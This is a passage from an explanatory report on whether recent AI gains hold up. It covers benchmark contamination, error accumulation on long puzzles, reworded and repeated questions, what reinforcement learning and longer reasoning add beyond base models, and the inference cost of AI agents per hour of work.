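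The most direct way to check for contamination is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on the original version, but Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5% on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, but memorization could also have inflated the original scores. Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new problems, so contamination, if there was any, inflated both models' scores but did not create Astra's improvement over Sol.

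## Whether the gains hold on reworded, longer and repeated problems

Most benchmarks test whether a model can solve a problem once, as written. A small error rate barely affects that score, but it can make a large difference when someone rewords the problem, makes it longer or asks it again.

### The arithmetic of long problems

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 99% of the time. It has even odds of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it has even odds of finishing 693. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting t steps right is p^t. The number of steps at which this falls to a chosen success rate s is

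H = ln(s) / ln(p)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length, so METR's time horizons could keep doubling while per-step accuracy rose by less each time.

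The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. LeCun's argument that long answers will almost always be wrong makes the same assumptions.

Correcting mistakes lets a model complete much longer tasks. If a program asks the model with 99% accuracy per step for each step three times and takes the majority answer, the majority is wrong only when at least two attempts fail. That happens about 0.03% of the time if the attempts fail independently. The task length at which the model has an even chance of finishing without an error then rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness that gives each step to a separate model call, takes votes until one answer is far enough ahead, and discards replies that look unreliable. The harness completed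 a puzzle of over a million steps without an error. This took inference compute and a good harness, not a better model, and the method works only for tasks that someone can divide into small steps in advance.

The formula is too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely. It also gives the wrong shape if a model's errors have a common cause, because the errors then cluster.

### Where Apple's puzzles broke the models

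The best-known test of longer problems is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple. They gave models four kinds of puzzle, gradually made each kind larger, and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

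The experiment mostly tested reasoning training and inference compute. It compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on large ones.

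The reasoning models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started writing less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

The arithmetic explains part of this. The table shows how often a solver with a steady error rate would finish.

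| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

When accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, even a solver with a constant error rate per move seems to collapse. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, and the models were failing most of the time soon after eight, which is a steeper drop than in any column of the table.

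Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out the relevant earlier tokens, add up over a long task until they tip the model into a wrong token. These inaccuracies are correlated, so the steady-error formula fits poorly. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a count of the wrong tokens that plausibly compete with the right one. When that count is two, the chance of completing a task of length *c* is

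accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose both formulas give a 50% chance of success at 69 steps. At 20 steps, the steady-error formula gives 82% and the accumulated-noise formula gives more than 99.9%. At 138 steps, they give 25% and 16%. Accumulated noise therefore keeps scores near perfect for many steps and then produces a sharp fall that looks like a collapse.

To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli told the models which disk to move at each step and scrambled the labels so that a memorized solution would be useless. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, roughly along the predicted curve. The formula also fitted most of their other tasks, but it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until they made the model follow one fixed method.

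The good fit shows that a steep fall is weaker evidence of a reasoning gap than it seems, because a model with exactly the right method can produce one. But a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that the noise exists.

In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but typically failed by the fourth or fifth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Length cannot explain the early failures, because a solver with even odds of making 100 correct moves should manage 11 equally hard ones about 93% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and that the models had therefore seen few of them. This looks more like the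 dependence on familiar cases that Marcus describes.

### The replies and the later tests

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections.

The strongest objection to the original study is that some of its River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, and the study counted every such attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these sizes and pointed out that models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

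Lawsen also argued that models were running out of tokens or cutting very long lists short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks, but the models failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A model that stops early to save space leaves an incomplete list, not an illegal move, so this objection explains little of the collapse at eight disks.

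Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, or at least remembered a program that appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry out the method themselves. The difference may not matter to a user who can run the program.

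Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the first two objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, running ten trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro at each puzzle size. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the current position with each request, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

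The next generation of models showed the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle. They read an abrupt fall as a sign that models match patterns instead of following an algorithm. That conclusion doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, as the table shows, and the paper gives the formula that explains why.

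### Carrying out a plan step by step

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named words one at a time. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right.

Models that had to answer immediately soon lost count. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. Larger models kept count for more turns, even when the smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single step. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that this benefit was shrinking, but they tested at most four sizes per model family and didn't fit a scaling law. The results favor larger models, which is evidence for scaling pretraining.

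The models also became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors there were in a model's recorded answers, the more it made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because a base model learns to continue text in the same style, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum likely. Larger models were no less affected. Some with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

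Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Or they may have treated each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but neither depends on making the model larger.

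Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words in one turn and looked for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below applies the steady-error formula to the results.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

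The models' single-step accuracies were too close for a benchmark of ordinary size to separate, but GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1 managed over 100. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from reasoning training and inference compute. The numbers can be added in any order, which makes the task easier than it looks. The runs might have been shorter if each step had depended on the last.

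### Larger models and longer lists

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how much model size helps, using five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by distillation, training smaller open models to imitate the full R1. The models had to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, or find the item at a given position. The lists had 2 to 500 items, and each model attempted more than 4,000 problems.

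The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length *n*:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on the shortest problems, p∞ is the rate it approaches on very long ones, and ν sets how slowly the success rate falls as problems get longer. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is 0, this is equivalent to the steady-error formula. For addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy per number from about 96.3% to 99.7%.

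Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. Doubling the length of list that a model could handle would therefore take about 2.7 times the parameters, and about seven times the compute if the training text grew in proportion, as the 2022 scaling law recommends. Laber and colleagues call these diminishing returns, and each added parameter does raise ν by less than the one before. But the gain in ν is large compared with the improvement in loss, which falls by only about 5% when the parameters double.

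When the larger models answered correctly, their answers were about as long as those of the smaller models, and a larger model uses more computation per token. Laber and colleagues suggest that the method may require a certain number of written steps, or that training rewarded correct answers without rewarding short ones.

These results conflict somewhat with those of Raju and Netrapalli, who found that the steady-error formula fitted the full R1 badly. The two teams used different tasks, and Laber and colleagues tested only a few short lengths, where the curves differ most. The exact shape of the decline is unsettled.

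Small distilled models are also a doubtful guide to the frontier. They learned by imitating another model, and the 70-billion-parameter one comes from a different base family than the rest, so its higher score may not be due to size alone. Laber and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of models and the mixed base families. By their formula, the largest model could add up about 80 numbers with 80% accuracy, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 in a slightly harder version of the task. The distilled family would need more than 8 trillion parameters to match that by size alone, so GPT-5's lead probably comes more from better training than from size.

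Newer frontier models still do worse as problems grow, though at very different rates. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on requests with up to 12 requirements, such as rules about length and format. It fitted a formula in which each added requirement multiplies the chance of meeting them all by a fixed factor. The factor was 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus but 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models. After 11 added requirements, Claude would keep 77% of its original success rate and DeepSeek under 3%. The exponential decline seems to occur in large models as well as small ones, and it can still be fast in a large model.

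*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found a similar decline in logical deduction in models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The hardest problems contained about 95 rules and 268 facts and required chains ten deductions deep. Qwen3.5 wrote longer chains of thought as the problems got deeper, without necessarily making more progress.

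Models can thus solve much longer problems before failing than they could in early 2025, but none of these studies shows a model unaffected by length.

### Rewording a problem the model can solve

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by several of the Apple researchers who ran the puzzle study, turned 100 arithmetic problems from a school-level benchmark into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Weaker models lost several percentage points of accuracy, while GPT-4o lost less than one. Changing the numbers hurt the weaker models more than changing the names.

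Adding an irrelevant fact lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Scores fell by about 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by about 65 for the worst of the small models. People also make this mistake, since school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, but they probably make it less often than the weaker models did.

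Yang and Wang (2026) ran a harder test of the same kind in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They asked models about impossible situations, with steel beams carrying more than their collapse load and disks spinning faster than their bursting speed. The models had to calculate several quantities and report whether they had solved the problem or could not. In separate questions, they had to calculate the limit itself.

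Claude Opus 5 calculated the limits almost perfectly but rejected only one of 20 impossible beams. In some answers, it stated that the load exceeded the limit but still reported the problem as "solved". When Yang and Wang gave it new designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected every impossible one and accepted every valid one, so it could do the reasoning but failed to use the result when asked a different question.

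This gap closed quickly. Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 beam problems, Opus 5 rejected one, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 20. The original wording didn't state one assumption about the beam's support, and on another reading only six of the 20 problems were impossible. Opus 4.8 rejected none of those six, Opus 5 rejected one and Opus 5.5 rejected all six, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the change. The improvement could have come from a better base model, or from reinforcement learning that happened to reward rejecting bad questions.

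### Asking an easy question sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, is the broadest recent test of both rewording and repetition. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that keep the logic but change details such as the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved its original question.

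Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times. They then calculated each model's accuracy on a single try and its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The difference was larger for lower-ranked models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91% on a single try and 63% on all 16.

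GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of attempts, and it answered 92.4% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that accuracy would give only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers. The model did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Asking again or taking a vote would not help with those questions.

Changing the wording or the picture often helped. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely than usual to fail another. This looks like the weakness that GSM-Symbolic was designed to find. But memorization of the originals can't explain much of it, because the originals were new and the variants were about equally hard. Different models also tended to fail the same version.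 In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so some small changes probably made a question harder for models without making its logic harder.

The newer model in each pair below did better, especially on the stricter measure.

| Model | One try | All 16 | All 16, math and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 84% | 45% | 70% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% | 57% | 77% | 42% |
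| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 50% | 71% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 74% | 83% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 83% | 93% | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |

The best models have almost closed the gap on short arithmetic, sorting and symbol-manipulation problems. But in 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a riddle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The smallest models still made mistakes in simple text procedures, and sometimes worked out the right result but wrote down a different one.

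The visual gap has narrowed but is still the largest, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, often when one object partly hid another. Extra inference compute helped much less here than with text, because a longer chain of thought can't recover an object the model missed. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its score on all 16 attempts rose from 55% to 98% for math and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

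These scores overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. People got 91% of the final original questions right on a single try, less than the best models, and were not tested on 16 tries in a row. They did best on the visual questions and worst on math and logic, the opposite of the models. By the definition used here, the remaining failures are therefore mostly gaps in perception, where the model misreads the picture and then reasons from that misreading.

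*HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks ranging from reading text in pictures to following moving objects.

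## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking add, and what they cost

Reasoning models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. The improvement came from reinforcement learning and inference compute. Their contributions are hard to separate because reinforcement learning makes a long chain of thought useful.

### How the training works

Suppose a developer trains a model on the question "What is the smallest prime factor of 391?" The answer is 17, which a program can check. In the setup from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the model writes 16 separate attempts, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ. The program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 17 and 0 to the others.

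If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences. It does this for 48 questions at a time, and the updated model writes the next set of attempts.

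If trying 2, 3, 5 and so on in order finds a prime factor more often than guessing does, the model will gradually learn to try them in order, without being shown how. The program checks only the answer, so it also rewards lucky guesses.

When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts gets at least one right in about 28% of groups of 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 contains a correct answer. This kind of training therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally, which is why some researchers doubt that it teaches anything new.

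### How longer thinking raises accuracy

A model that has to name a factor of 391 immediately can do little more than guess. If it can write first, it can try 7, 11, 13 and 17 in turn, then multiply 17 by 23 to check the result. Writing gives it more sequential steps, as the theorems about chains of thought predict, and a chance to catch mistakes. Reinforcement learning can make these chains very long. In most of its runs, *The Art of Scaling* stopped the model's thinking after about 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence saying that time was up.

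Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads OpenAI's launch chart for o1 as showing that 100 times the inference compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. He finds a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1.

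*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that scores level off beyond a certain number of thinking tokens in every release period it examined. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given inference budget, so longer thinking can't fully replace a better model.

Ord tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of length by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.6, which was probably its starting point. When both wrote about the same amount, 3.7 was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. In an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he attributed 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% of the gain on a mock AIME to longer thinking. This probably understates the effect of training,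 because training taught the newer model to use the extra tokens, which the older one might have wasted.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

To find out whether training creates an ability or only makes it more reliable, researchers give the untrained model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

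pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so its pass@100 is about 87%. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt may therefore solve most problems within 100.

Averaging over a whole benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving six and no chance of solving the other four.

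| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 45 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

The base model can solve more of the problems in a hundred attempts, but most users would prefer the trained model, because they want one good answer and may have no way to pick the correct one out of a hundred.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

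In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

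A model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 problems in an easier set. The programming results also showed the same pattern, even though guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

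They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about the same as for the base model's own more typical answers, which suggests that training had mostly selected from solutions the base model could already produce. This test covered only two AIME problems.

By contrast, distillation, which trained a small model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, produced a model that beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher model can pass on new ways of reasoning but that current reinforcement learning can't create them. However, R1 was a product of reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, so the small model may have gained from that training, the larger model's pretraining, or both.

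Even on this account, reinforcement learning could still improve models a good deal. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and each left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. They did not test whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model.

### Problems that only the trained model solved

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, trained a model for longer. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond its original abilities. The run took the equivalent of 16,000 hours on one GPU.

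Later work found that the result depends on the task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. On most benchmarks, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

The same study sorted solutions by basic strategy, such as checking every case or doing a binary search. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used in 16 attempts. That is weak evidence of a new strategy, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

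*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used a stricter cutoff, tracking problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model became able to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve others. Chance could explain part of this too. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% on a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and might then solve it on a later try.

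The cleanest evidence comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. Training on problems far beyond the model's ability brought no such gain.

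If this holds for larger models, reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities in stages. After each round, the model can occasionally solve slightly harder problems, and the next round can train on those. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems this way and updating the choice as the model improves.

Learning to combine skills seems to need a similar start. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning brought no improvement on chains of three to five problems when the model had seen no examples of chaining. After the model had seen some two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to the longer chains. Similarly, in Qu's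 own tests on three small models, a model that reliably carried out every part could still fail to learn the combination if it never happened to produce a complete solution.

Reinforcement learning also seems limited in how novel a solution it can produce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) taught a model programming tasks it had almost never solved before. The model could combine the skills it had learned, but its score stayed near zero on tasks that required a fundamentally different kind of solution.

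### When making a rare success common counts as a new ability

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanded capability as solving a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. This definition is clear but very hard to satisfy, because a language model in principle gives every token some probability. With unlimited attempts, the base model would eventually write any proof that fits within its output limit, so the two models can be distinguished only by what they solve in a practical number of attempts.

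On long problems, a modest gain in reliability per step can amount to a new ability. A base model that gets each step of a 200-step proof right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the accuracy per step to 99.9%, the model will complete it 82% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it was too unreliable to produce the whole proof in practice.

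Yue and colleagues are therefore probably right that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the base model can already do, at least in the models they tested. This implies that reinforcement learning will struggle to close a gap if the base model never succeeds, even by accident. It could still close other gaps, especially on long problems, where the gap may consist of unreliable steps. Outsiders can't compare the leading models of 2026 with their base models, which are private.

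### The ceiling of a training run

*The Art of Scaling* gives the most careful account of the gains from reinforcement learning. Its S-curve, introduced earlier, has a ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. Suppose, with invented numbers and a steepness of 1, that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half the total gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. It would score 40% at that point, 56% after 10,000 GPU-hours and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute would add about three points.

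The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In its largest run, it fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This is a good result, although it extends the curve by only a factor of two.

The ceiling depends on the training method. The study's best method had a fitted ceiling of 61% on held-out mathematics problems. With an earlier version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer chains of thought slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

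A larger model also leveled off at a much higher performance, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A run that levels off may therefore need a better method or a better base model, and more pretraining is one way to improve the base model.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves performance much less per unit of compute than the other two kinds of scaling. In the o1 chart, 100 times the training compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the slope he found for inference. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 shows a roughly similar trend, with scores rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

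He compares this with pretraining using two older estimates that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference for the same gain, so matching one full GPT generation would take about a million times the compute. He thinks this is plausible because reinforcement learning gives a model so little information. A model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, while in pretraining it gets a correction on every token.

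Scaling up reinforcement learning still seemed to add little to total training compute because it started from almost nothing. That advantage ends once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. That November, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from reinforcement learning before these low-compute gains ended.

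The figure of one million is the least reliable part of the argument because it combines several rough estimates, and small changes to them change the result a lot. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, it would be about 30,000.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference often gives better returns on tasks a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence on reinforcement learning limited, because Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on company charts. It also notes that the best method in *The Art of Scaling* had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently at the time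 of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost.

Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference compute doesn't apply to those tasks.

### Epoch's forecast a year later

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training reduces the pretraining compute needed by a factor of ten, which makes it look more efficient than Ord's figures do. However, the estimate came from limited data and varied by benchmark. Some of that compute probably moved to inference, which users pay for. MIRI estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it, which is close to the 30-fold increase in length that Ord found for Claude.

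Epoch AI also forecast in September 2025 that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing tenfold every four months for much more than a year. That rate comes to a thousandfold a year, far faster than the largest training systems were growing, so it could last only while reinforcement learning used a small share of total training compute.

The forecast has very likely come true, but no company has published the figures that would confirm it. OpenAI returned to a larger training run with GPT-6 Astra, which fits the forecast. METR researchers have also suggested that gains from longer thinking slowed in 2026 while gains from pretraining sped up, which fits it too.

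Overall progress did not slow down, since Astra's score on Epoch AI's index was close to the earlier trend. Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, but his essay also assumed that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply a few months after he wrote it.

### What an hour of AI work costs

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks a model can complete, but not what the attempts cost. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimated an hourly rate for AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the best models become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

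He read the rates from a METR chart of spending against time horizon, on which a human engineer cost about $120 an hour.

| Model | Cheaper case | Near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 90-minute tasks |

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable inference spending. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that its costs for OpenAI models might be several times too high because METR had estimated them from o1's prices.

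In February 2026, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argued that a rising cost per task can be harmless. If one model does a one-hour job for $4 and a later model does an eight-hour job for $32, each job costs the same fraction of what an engineer would be paid to do it. Spending becomes a problem only when that fraction rises. Redwood Research suspected that it had not risen for most of the progress in 2025, though this first essay relied on invented data.

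Redwood Research later tested the idea on METR's records. When a model succeeded at a task near its 50% time horizon, the attempt typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share had not risen as models improved. Limiting spending to one thirty-second of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in time horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

The two analyses disagree largely because they measure cost differently. Ord used the spending limit at which a model reaches a given horizon. The longest tasks a model completes raise its fitted horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to cover them, even though most shorter tasks cost far less. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while its successful attempts at tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

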